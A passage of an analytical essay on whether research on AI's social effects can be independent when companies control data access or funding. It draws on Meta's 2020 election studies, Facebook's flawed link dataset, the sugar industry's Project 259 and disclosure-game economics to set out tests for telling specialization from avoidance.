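Access for societal research grew in 2026, but mostly through data from OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange and Anthropic's pilot. As the companies describe them, these programs don't offer activations, unreleased models or versions without filters, though individual researchers may have private arrangements. Some new laws also reach beyond catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues cite a New York City law on hiring software and a September 2026 California law on companion chatbots and children as part of a move toward compulsory audits and similar assessments. But an audit checks whether a company meets a set standard,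 and researchers may have questions the law didn't anticipate.

Many societal researchers wouldn't need the most sensitive access. When OpenAI's 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, outsiders with access to the versions from before and after the update could have assigned volunteers to each and measured the difference. Charnock and colleagues place access to multiple versions of a model at the lowest of their three levels. OpenAI would have had to keep the old version running and let researchers use it, but not show them any source code, training data or private conversations.

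## Can research be independent when the company controls access or pays for it?

Researchers can do honest, careful work with data or money from the company they study, but the company still affects what the public learns. It can decide who gets access, which questions they may ask, what they can see and what they may publish. Most AI companies' programs for outside researchers are too new to have much of a record, so the closest precedent is social media. Since 2018, Meta (then called Facebook) has tried several ways of working with outside researchers.

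### Facebook's data on shared links

Facebook helped found Social Science One, a research consortium at Harvard, to give academics data for studying social media and democracy. The main dataset covered every web link shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. Researchers could see how many people viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. According to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*, legal and technical problems delayed the data, and researchers were frustrated that Facebook's privacy protections made it less detailed.

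In September 2021 Facebook admitted a serious error in the American data. The company had left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. At least 110 researchers had already received the data. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, caught the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published on its top posts. Facebook called the omission a technical error.

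The data error made Facebook look worse, so the company probably didn't make it to flatter itself. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*, the share of December 2018 clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. In a representative sample of internet users, however, the share was only 2.5%. Most of the remaining gap came from the rule about 100 public shares, since people who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links.

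So a rule known to everyone distorted the result more than the mistake did. AI companies use similar cutoffs when they drop small clusters of conversations. Researchers found both problems at Facebook because they had other data for comparison, which they often lack for private chats.

### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta's researchers and 17 academics began a joint project on Facebook, Instagram and the US presidential election. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker put together the academic team. The founders of Social Science One had recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

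The rules gave the academics substantial protection. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of each paper, and that Meta couldn't block any results. The team registered its plans publicly before the data were available. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. However, Meta's employees were coauthors, and only they could handle the raw data. The company could also refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds.

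For three months, Facebook showed about half of 23,377 volunteers fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw and 53.7% of what the other volunteers saw. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Outsiders could hardly have run this experiment without Facebook, but Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't capture the effects of years of earlier use.

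### "Independence by permission"

The project's official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project wasn't a model for future collaborations because it offered only "independence by permission". He explained why in an interview for Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

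Meta limited which questions the academics could ask. They could study what happened when people quit Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but not invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Meta refused one team's request for data on which users were connected to each other. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing network data would have been possible, because another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew.

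Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization. But experiments are also quicker to analyze, which is an innocent reason to start with them, and the academics agreed to the order.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintains that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's report partly supports this. He found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*.

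The academics couldn't control how Meta presented their work. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner, officials at *Science* and some of the academics thought he was overstating or mischaracterizing the findings. Meta objected to the journal's headline, "Wired to Split", and asked it to add a question mark, but *Science* refused.

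### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

A more serious dispute concerned a study led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, which compared users given a chronological feed with users who kept Facebook's algorithm. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, so readers could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

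But Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm around the election, partly to push down unreliable news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the paper didn't report these changes. Using the dataset on shared links, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between November 2020 and March 2021.

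If the temporary changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the gap between the two feeds would have been roughly 22% without them (1 − 0.591/0.76), instead of 40.9%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the fall overlapped with only about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge in misinformation around the election might have affected their estimate. The algorithm may therefore still have reduced misinformation in normal times, but by much less than 40.9%.

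Guess and his coauthors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta told *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner remembered little discussion of the changes among the researchers, although Facebook had publicly announced that it was changing the algorithm.

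*Science* published an editorial to warn readers more prominently about the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The full list of 63 changes still isn't public. Tech Policy Press found descriptions of only 12, in a leaked congressional memo.

The academics had registered their plans in advance, but this did not limit what Meta did to its product. A company could likewise update a chatbot's model halfway through a study of emotional reliance on it. Researchers would need a dated record of such changes, including any that applied only to some users.

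### Access that a company can end

Bagchi and colleagues could question a study done with Meta's help because they had a separate Facebook dataset. Meta gave them this dataset under an agreement but didn't fund, oversee or review their work. But by September 2024, Meta hadn't updated the dataset for two years.

Meta has also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Even when it was available, it didn't show users how many people a post had reached. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* reports that a former overseer of CrowdTangle left Facebook because he believed the company "does not want to invest in understanding the impact of its core products".

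Meta shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which it said offered fuller data. Researchers have to apply for access, and so does anyone who wants to check their results. For instance, *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia* used posts from the library and directs readers to Meta for the data instead of sharing it.

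### What sponsorship does to results

Money can bias research even if the sponsor never sees a draft. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers on drug and medical device research, many of which compared the results of manufacturer-sponsored studies with those of other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | If the figure for other studies were 50% |
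|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) | 64% |
| Overall conclusions favor the sponsor's product | 1.34 times as likely | 67% |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely (0.70 to 0.98) | 42% |

The last column is only an illustration. The comparison of conclusions with results rests on just six papers.

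Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for poor methods couldn't explain these differences. Some of the gap could arise because companies sponsor studies of the products most likely to work. Bias may also enter through choices that each look reasonable, such as which treatment to compare a drug with. Lisa Bero, a coauthor, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle biases.

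A sponsor can also change a field by choosing whom to support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this industrial selection in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose 50 researchers use short experiments that rarely find harm, and 50 use longer studies that often do. If a company funds only the first 50 and this doubles their output, two-thirds of new studies will use the short design, up from half, even if nobody changes a method or hides a result.

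Standards of proof can differ too. In one of the election studies, people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The p-value was 0.015, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. When the team adjusted for the many outcomes it had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers had used a cutoff of 0.1 when they reported benefits to wellbeing. The adjustment was good practice, and the academics controlled the analysis. But readers who compare published benefits with published harms may be comparing findings held to different standards.

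### Hidden ties to industry

Readers often can't tell which studies have company support. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found recent ties to industry in about half of the papers it examined, but only 20% revealed them anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' disclosure rules covered.

A small group of academics had most of the ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* added up the years in which each author had received funding from a company or worked with its staff, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The editors who handled the papers were more likely than the authors to have ties. If anonymous reviewers resembled the few who gave their names, about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

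A tie to a company isn't proof of bias. The paper counts anyone who once coauthored with a Google employee as having a tie, even in a study of Facebook. It also can't show whether companies change researchers' interests or choose researchers who already share the companies' interests. But it probably misses many payments, because public records revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding.

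There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for research on AI and society, though three of the companies whose ties the paper counted, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are also major AI developers. Some of the sums given to academic AI research are large. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) mentions an AI institute at Harvard that received $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder and his wife.

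The figures from medicine aren't estimates for AI. A drug trial usually tests whether the sponsor's product works, while an economist with a grant from an AI company may be studying unemployment insurance, and the company may not care about the result. But medical researchers can buy a drug and test it without the maker's help. Heiss and Freiling stress that social media researchers depend on companies for data as well as money, which gives the companies more ways to influence results. Researchers who study chatbot use depend on companies in much the same way.

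### Anthropic's $200 million fund

In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how society could prepare for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five priorities.

| Priority | Example of what the fund could pay for |
|---|---|
| AI's effects on workers within firms | Comparing AI systems designed with workers to systems imposed by managers |
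| Helping people through job changes | Rapidly expanding a state's training programs as a "fire drill" |
| Income support for displaced workers | Extending unemployment benefits automatically when an industry sheds jobs |
| Giving workers a stake in growth from AI | Testing investment accounts or dividends |
| Public investment | Guaranteeing jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time |

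Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so there would be roughly seven to 40 of them. Anthropic won't fund anything below $1 million, because it found that many small grants were hard to manage. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own. These rules favor established institutions. A small group with an unusual idea would have to join a larger organization's proposal.

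The size of the grants makes sense because the research Anthropic has in mind involves paying people a livable income for years. That is expensive, and few other funders would do it. Anthropic also wants grantees to publish what they learn at key milestones, so that governments don't have to wait for a final paper.

Because the fund focuses on interventions, it mostly supports research on how workers, employers and governments should respond to AI. It gives less attention to measuring how many jobs AI has already eliminated, and none of its priorities covers emotional reliance, competition between AI companies, or whether developers should release their models more slowly. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside these priorities but is more likely to fund those within them.

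This resembles a strategy that Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research that draws attention to causes of harm other than its product. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. But the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic openly assumes that AI may put many people out of work, and the fund could pay for studies of taxes that Anthropic itself might have to pay, such as taxes on computing power or on the text that AI models process. The fund's first priority also includes research on how the design of AI systems affects workers.

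Anthropic would be paying outsiders for research they can probably do at a lower opportunity cost than Anthropic can, which fits comparative advantage well. But the agenda offers them money and no usage data. Researchers might need chat records to study why workers stop using their own skills, though they may not need them to test a training program.

### The four points of control

The programs leave outsiders free at different points.

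| Program | Who gets in | Which questions | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 election studies | Academics recruited by two professors | Effects of existing features | Results and code, but no raw data | Any finding, within legal and privacy limits |
| OpenAI's Exchange | Researchers OpenAI selects | Mainly economic questions on OpenAI's list | Approved usage data, but no conversations | Work that has gone through OpenAI's review |
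| Anthropic's pilot | Three groups Anthropic chose | The groups' own, after legal and privacy checks | Aggregate results | Inconvenient findings too, after a limited review |
| Anthropic's fund | Institutions that can run large projects | Mainly interventions | Data they collect themselves | No terms in the research agenda |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four organizations | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Selected models, records and staff | Findings without confidential details |

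A promise not to censor results does less to protect independence if the company has already turned down the awkward questions. In the call for proposals for its Exchange, OpenAI asks applicants to list the analyses and outputs that will be out of scope. This helps OpenAI plan the work and protect privacy, but it could make surprising results harder to follow up. If a team studying productivity noticed signs of dependence, it might need new permission to investigate.

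A company's control over who gets access is the hardest kind for the public to judge. A researcher may complain if the company censors a paper, but a rejected proposal leaves no paper for the public to miss. The company could make its choices easier to judge by publishing the topics of rejected proposals without the applicants' names. It could also let an outside panel choose the proposals, much as Heiss and Freiling want independent agencies to distribute companies' research money.

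### Whether conditional access is better than none

The best argument for accepting a company's conditions is that some research is impossible otherwise. Wagner believes the academics couldn't have written several of the election papers without Meta. Academics on the project told Times Higher Education that it showed the huge value of such data, though they warned against copying its model. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger agreed with Wagner that the research was excellent and that it was independent only by permission.

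Research under conditional access also takes time away from other research. The election project took three years to produce its first papers, and Wagner noted that it kept the academics from doing other research that might have influenced policy. Even when a company grants access, slow approvals and restricted data can lengthen a study enough that a university loses its comparative advantage.

The program also puts researchers outside it at a disadvantage. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that papers with ties to industry got about twice as much attention as others, perhaps because companies have unusual data or good publicity departments. A few privileged studies could therefore overshadow independent ones that reach different conclusions. Dubicka, Graham and colleagues argue in *Industry collaboration* (2025) that advice to individual researchers isn't enough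 to manage such risks, and call for specialist ethical oversight of work with technology companies.

Even so, a single study done on a company's terms is usually better than no study, as long as readers know the terms. But the arrangement is a bad one if the company uses the program as a reason to close off data that everyone else could use. Meta's dataset on links was slow to arrive, incomplete and for a time badly wrong, but it let people outside the election project check one of that project's main findings. Anthropic's public release of the pilot's aggregate results could allow similar checks, within limits.

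A legal right to data would make researchers depend less on a company's goodwill, but it wouldn't remove the company's influence. *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* (Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin, 2025) warns that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly with such laws. Researchers would still need a way to find out what a company had left out, as Giglietto did with Facebook's published figures.

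## How can specialization be told from avoidance?

Either specialization or avoidance would leave an AI company with few papers on a topic. To tell them apart, outsiders need evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

Specialization and avoidance predict different behavior that outsiders can sometimes observe, such as whether the company shares its data and what it does after an unwelcome result. Managers' own accounts may not help, since even sincere ones can reflect a fear of bad press.

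### Undone science and strategic ignorance

Sociologists have studied similar gaps in other industries. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title as a term for research that nobody funds or finishes, even though social movements or other civic groups think it could benefit many people. David Hess, one of the coauthors, had earlier written about missing knowledge that would have helped such groups challenge an industry or a government. Powerful groups set the priorities of both public and private funders, so research tends to reflect the interests of those powerful groups. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because funders disagree and some projects need no grant.

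One of their cases closely resembles the argument from comparative advantage. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an American and Canadian advisory body, wanted the chemical industry to give up most uses of chlorine, which would have required alternatives. The industry tacitly left developing them to "whichever agency or organization might care to undertake it", but few scientists did this work and there was little money for it. The industry regarded chlorine chemistry as inevitable, so its managers may honestly have seen no point in the research.

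Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, studies how organizations benefit from not knowing things. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she argues that ignorance can help an organization deny liability after a crisis. Her main example is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She suggests that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim they know the least about a drug's safety and effectiveness. In the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), she describes two ways of using ignorance: concealing uncomfortable facts and refusing to ask the right questions. An investigator may find documents that reveal the first, but the second may leave no such evidence.

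### The sugar industry's rat study

In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry group, launched Project 259, a study of how gut bacteria affect rats' response to sugar. The foundation paid W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham $29,304 over 27 months. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs the project's history from internal documents.

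An early experiment suggested that sugar, compared with starch, might raise the activity of an enzyme that other researchers had associated with bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported that rats raised without bacteria and fed a high-sugar diet had much lower triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than ordinary rats on a standard diet. He wrote that if the germ-free rats' triglycerides rose on a sugar diet once they had normal gut bacteria, this would prove that bacteria played a part. He needed 12 more weeks of funding. In September the foundation's vice president of research told executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation didn't extend the funding.

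Kearns and colleagues found no published results. They doubt that the foundation was worried about the study's quality, because a later internal report accepted that bacteria had probably helped turn sugar into triglycerides. Publication could also have been costly. In October 1969 American regulators had removed cyclamates, a rival group of sweeteners, from the list of foods recognized as safe after rats developed bladder tumors.

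The Sugar Association, a trade group, gives a different explanation in Carey (2017), *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago*: the foundation was splitting into two organizations, the project was late and well over budget, and the British Nutrition Foundation was supposed to finish it. The association's president also pointed out that Gary Taubes, who wrote a book against sugar, had helped pay for the investigation. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the results never appeared. Pover may have failed to find another funder, or may have finished and been unable to publish. People still disagree about the motive even though they have the sponsor's own records, which outsiders rarely have for an AI company.

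### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, people can treat a company's silence as bad news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes the argument. In an invented example, five AI companies have measured how their chatbots affect users' wellbeing and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where higher is better. Each company can prove its score for free and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. Readers know the five scores but not which company has which.

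1. If every company stays silent, readers assume that each has the average score of 50. The companies with 75 and 100 can do better by publishing.
2. Readers then know that the silent companies have 0, 25 and 50, which average 25. The company with 50 publishes.
3. The two remaining scores average 12.5, so the company with 25 publishes.
4. Only the company with 0 is still silent, and readers can work out why.

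Economists call this unraveling. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind it: the company always has the information and everyone knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. If publishing cost the equivalent of 15 points, the company with 25 would net 10, less than the 12.5 it gets by staying silent. Readers could still infer that a silent company had a poor score, but not that it had the worst one.

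The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have never measured their effects, and that 10 have each of the five scores (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100). The 50 that don't know their scores stay silent, as do the 20 that scored 0 or 25. Readers can't tell these 70 apart, so they assign each the group's average score, which is about 39 ((50 × 50 + 20 × 12.5)/70). About 71% of the silent companies don't know their scores, and the rest are withholding low ones. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling fails here because a company can't prove that it has no evidence.

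Dye's reply fits AI companies fairly well. Outsiders know that a company has chat records, but often not whether anyone there has used them to measure dependence. The company also can't easily prove a good result, because readers can't check the private conversations behind it. Another possible explanation for silence, from the CLS Blue Sky Blog's article, is that companies don't know what their audience wants. A figure on how often a chatbot refuses to discuss medicine, for instance, might please some readers and anger others. In a model from *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), those whose information is old enough stay silent because proving it costs more than it is worth. That could easily happen with AI, since a company may replace an AI model before a study of it is ready.

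Unlike the companies in the example, a real AI company can choose whether to measure. If it could always hide a bad score, measuring could only help its reputation, and the only drawback would be the expense. Choosing not to measure makes more sense if a lawsuit or a leak might later reveal what the company knew. Asking companies to say publicly whether they have studied a question, even if they don't share the answer, would make their silence about the results easier to interpret.

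### Six tests

Silence is therefore weak evidence by itself. The following tests look for behavior that specialization and avoidance make more or less likely.

| Question | What specialization predicts | What avoidance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company lack an advantage in the topic? | Yes, because it leaves topics that outsiders can study at a lower opportunity cost | Not necessarily, because it leaves threatening topics even if only it has the data |
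| Does it hand over the inputs? | Yes, within reasonable limits on privacy and secrecy | No, or only for harmless questions |
| Does anyone outside take the topic up? | Usually, and the company helps or steps in if nobody does | Perhaps, but the company stays away either way |
| Does it publish favorable and unfavorable results alike? | Yes, in whatever it does publish | No, mostly favorable ones |
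| Does it study the question privately? | Little, beyond what its products require | Either a lot, without publishing, or not at all because it would rather not know |
| Does its policy change when results turn bad? | No, unless the costs have changed too | Yes, by ending studies, cutting access or tightening review |

### Testing the division of labor

Outsiders can rarely measure a company's opportunity costs, but they can compare how much it publishes on questions that would probably cost it about the same to study. For example, chat records could help show both how much time a chatbot saves people and how many people depend on it too much. If a company often publishes on time savings and never on dependence, cost is a doubtful explanation for the difference. The comparison can mislead because dependence is harder to define, and studying it may require psychologists and months of records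 on the same users. A company may also study time savings more because its customers ask about them. Conversely, a company that lacks an advantage in a topic may still be avoiding it, and may be relieved that someone else can plausibly do the work.

A company that wants outsiders to do a study has a reason to give them data, but withholding it is only modest evidence of avoidance, because a company that is specializing can also withhold data to protect privacy or trade secrets. Treating similar requests differently is stronger evidence. If a company releases national totals for conversations about coding but not about loneliness, privacy is a weaker excuse than it would be for withholding individual chats.

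Shared data can also be less useful than it looks. In a study of HIV clinics, *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge* (2012), Carol Heimer describes people burying awkward information under regulatory paperwork or using the division of labor as a pretext "to keep key facts apart". An AI company could give economists data on work and psychologists data on loneliness, but let no one combine the two to find out whether people who lost their jobs became more dependent on its chatbot. A privacy rule against combining sensitive records could have the same effect, so this pattern wouldn't prove avoidance.

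A company's decision to leave a topic to outsiders looks more reasonable if they take it up, though they may have done so because they suspected the company of avoiding it. The company's response when nobody takes up the topic is more informative. If it cares about the result and left the work to others because of cost, it should eventually offer money or data, or do some of the work itself. Outsiders' lack of interest can also mislead, since it may reflect a shortage of grants. A company that does nothing may reasonably think the question isn't worth anyone's time.

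It also matters whether outsiders and the company are studying the same question. Frickel and colleagues describe how people living near chemical plants in Norco, Louisiana, used cheap devices called buckets to collect air for a few minutes when pollution seemed worst. They found very high levels of toxic chemicals, and in 2002 Shell began extensive monitoring. But Shell's program concentrated on long-term averages, so it couldn't show how the short spikes affected people's health. Similarly, an AI company could respond to reports of users in crisis by publishing the average wellbeing of all its users. That average might be accurate and worth knowing, but it would reveal little about the users in crisis.

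### Testing what happens to the results

A company that leaves most research on a topic to others may still publish a few studies. If it is specializing, it should be about as likely to publish unfavorable results as favorable ones. One-sided publication is a warning sign of avoidance. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* notes that when research on a product's risks is missing, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting its safety and effectiveness.

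A short run of favorable results is weak evidence that a company is withholding unfavorable ones, however. If half of a company's studies found harm, six published studies would all be favorable by chance only about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). If a fifth found harm, this would happen about 26% of the time (0.8^6). The product may be mostly beneficial, or unfavorable studies may take longer because staff check them more carefully. A company can also make its results look better by choosing the period a study covers. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of someone who claims a shorter trading record to leave out low returns. Outsiders could judge much better if companies registered their studies before seeing the results, because they would know how many were never published.

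A large private research program on a topic is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company leaves that topic to outside researchers because it can't spare the staff. Kearns and colleagues write that the tobacco industry's research on its products' health effects was often decades ahead of other scientists' work, and that companies didn't publish results that hurt their case. Private research also undermines Dye's innocent explanation, because the company can no longer say that it doesn't know.

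Finding no private research doesn't show that a company is specializing, since it may prefer not to look. Private research isn't always a sign of avoidance, either. A company has to test its product before changing it, and Delaney and colleagues note good reasons for not publishing some safety research. Outsiders also learn about private studies mostly from leaks and lawsuits. People tend to sue companies they already suspect of causing harm, so the known cases can't show how common such studies are.

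Changes in policy may be the most revealing evidence, if outsiders can date them. When a company ends a study soon after a bad result, it is hard to attribute the decision to costs that were there all along. The sugar foundation's Project 259 fits this pattern, but a study can also end for ordinary reasons soon after a bad result. One could check whether the foundation continued other projects that were late and over budget but had more welcome results.

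A dispute about Meta raises the same problem. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury (Carrier Management, 2025). According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. American school districts suing Meta allege in a court filing that the company called off further work instead of publishing. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed (The National, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025). Meta's explanation would be stronger if its researchers had recorded the flaw before they saw the results, and weaker if Meta had accepted the same method in studies with more favorable results.

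### Combining the evidence

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the initial odds of avoidance against specialization by each sign's probability under avoidance divided by its probability under specialization. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the two explanations start out equally likely.

| Evidence, in order | Probability under avoidance | Probability under specialization | Ratio | Chance of avoidance afterward |
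|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few papers on the topic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| The company withholds data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| It publishes mostly favorable results | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 90% |

The small number of papers does not change the odds that a company is avoiding a topic rather than specializing. Withholding data raises those odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. One-sided publication then multiplies them by six, to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

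Good behavior is evidence against avoidance. On these numbers, a specializing company shares its data 40% of the time and an avoiding one 10% of the time, so sharing would lower the chance of avoidance from 50% to 20%. Withholding changes the chance much less, because many specializing companies also withhold data, while few avoiding ones share it. If the company also published good and bad results alike, the chance of avoidance would fall to 10%.

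The 90% figure assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether the company is specializing or avoiding, and they may not be. A cautious legal department could both refuse to share data and hold up unflattering papers, even at a company that leaves the topic to others because of cost. If every specializing company with one-sided publications also withheld data, the probability of seeing both signs under specialization would be 0.1 instead of 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1), and the probability of avoidance would fall to about 84%.

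Counting one decision several times overstates the chance of avoidance. If a company withholds chat records, safety flags and experimental results, treating these as three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises the chance of avoidance from 50% to 77%. If all three refusals come from a single rule against sharing data, they should count as one sign, which raises the chance only to 60%.

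The choice of numbers can matter even more. If a very good product raised the probability of one-sided publication under specialization from 0.1 to 0.3, the final probability of avoidance would be 75% instead of 90%. If that probability stayed at 0.1, someone who started with a 20% chance of avoidance would end at 69%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions people disagree about.

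### Mixed motives

Specialization and avoidance can both motivate the same company. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' choice of research topics to commercial motives and ideological influences, and people in different parts of a company may have different reasons for the same decision. Asking whether fear of the findings changed the decision is therefore often more useful than asking whether anyone felt it.

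In the worked example of the labor study, fear of bad press raised the company's threshold for doing the study itself from 20 months of university work to 50. The fear therefore changes the company's decision only if the university needs between 20 and 50 months. Below 20, the company would leave the study to the university anyway, and above 50 it would do the study despite the fear. An embarrassing email from a manager would show that the fear existed, but not whether it changed the decision.

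A company can also avoid a topic without executives planning it or employees intending to hide anything from the public. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, treat willful ignorance as a matter of degree that depends on how much people prefer not to know and how hard it would be to find out. They contrast a new trader who struggles to understand risky mortgage securities with a senior partner who could understand them but would rather not. At an AI company, a junior engineer may have no way to investigate users' dependence, while a manager who could order a study from existing records might decide that it isn't her job. Employees may also avoid questions that could complicate their work or harm their careers.

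### Gaps that nobody chose

Some gaps come from habit, hiring or academic fashion. A company that recruits mostly machine learning researchers will end up studying many questions that interest them, and its teams may keep using measures they already have. Outside the company, young academics may choose topics that the leading conferences tend to accept. A subject can then go unstudied without anyone having decided to leave it out. Frickel and colleagues mention a similar problem in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the US government's environmental testing unintentionally left gaps in knowledge.

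Pressure from outsiders can also leave topics unstudied. Frickel and colleagues describe interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, many of whom spoke of unwritten rules about what they couldn't study. Some avoided certain animal experiments because they feared activists, and some alcohol researchers stayed away from trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation. An AI company might likewise refuse to run experiments on lonely users because the experiments themselves would cause an outcry, whatever the results. From outside, this would look much the same as fear of the findings.

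Leaving out unchosen gaps can make avoidance look too likely. Suppose specialization, avoidance and an unchosen gap each start with a one in three chance. A company with an unchosen gap might withhold data 80% of the time, because nobody has set up a way to share it, and publish mostly favorable results 20% of the time. If a company does both, the chance of avoidance is about 71%, compared with 90% when unchosen gaps are left out. The chance of an unchosen gap is 21%, and the chance of specialization is 8%.

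Gaps that nobody chose should be easier to close once someone points them out. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical researchers long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. Alvesson and colleagues describe a similar case inside a school, where one principal had not checked whether teachers were meeting their stated standards, and a successor found out by visiting classrooms.

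A company that has overlooked a topic may respond to a specific public request by starting a study or offering data. A refusal could still have a good reason, such as cost or privacy, but the company could no longer say that it hadn't noticed the gap. Outsiders could also track what the company shares, studies and publishes from the date of the request.

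## What do the tests show for jobs, emotional reliance and regulation?

The six tests give different results for the three topics. On jobs, OpenAI has been accused of holding back bad news, but what OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then broadly agrees with independent research. On emotional reliance, companies have most of the evidence and have released little of it. On regulation, outsiders can do most of the research, but companies haven't left the subject to them.

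### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic downsides, such as job losses. According to Landymore's *Closed Book*, WIRED's four sources said that frustration over this had led at least two members of the economic research team to quit.

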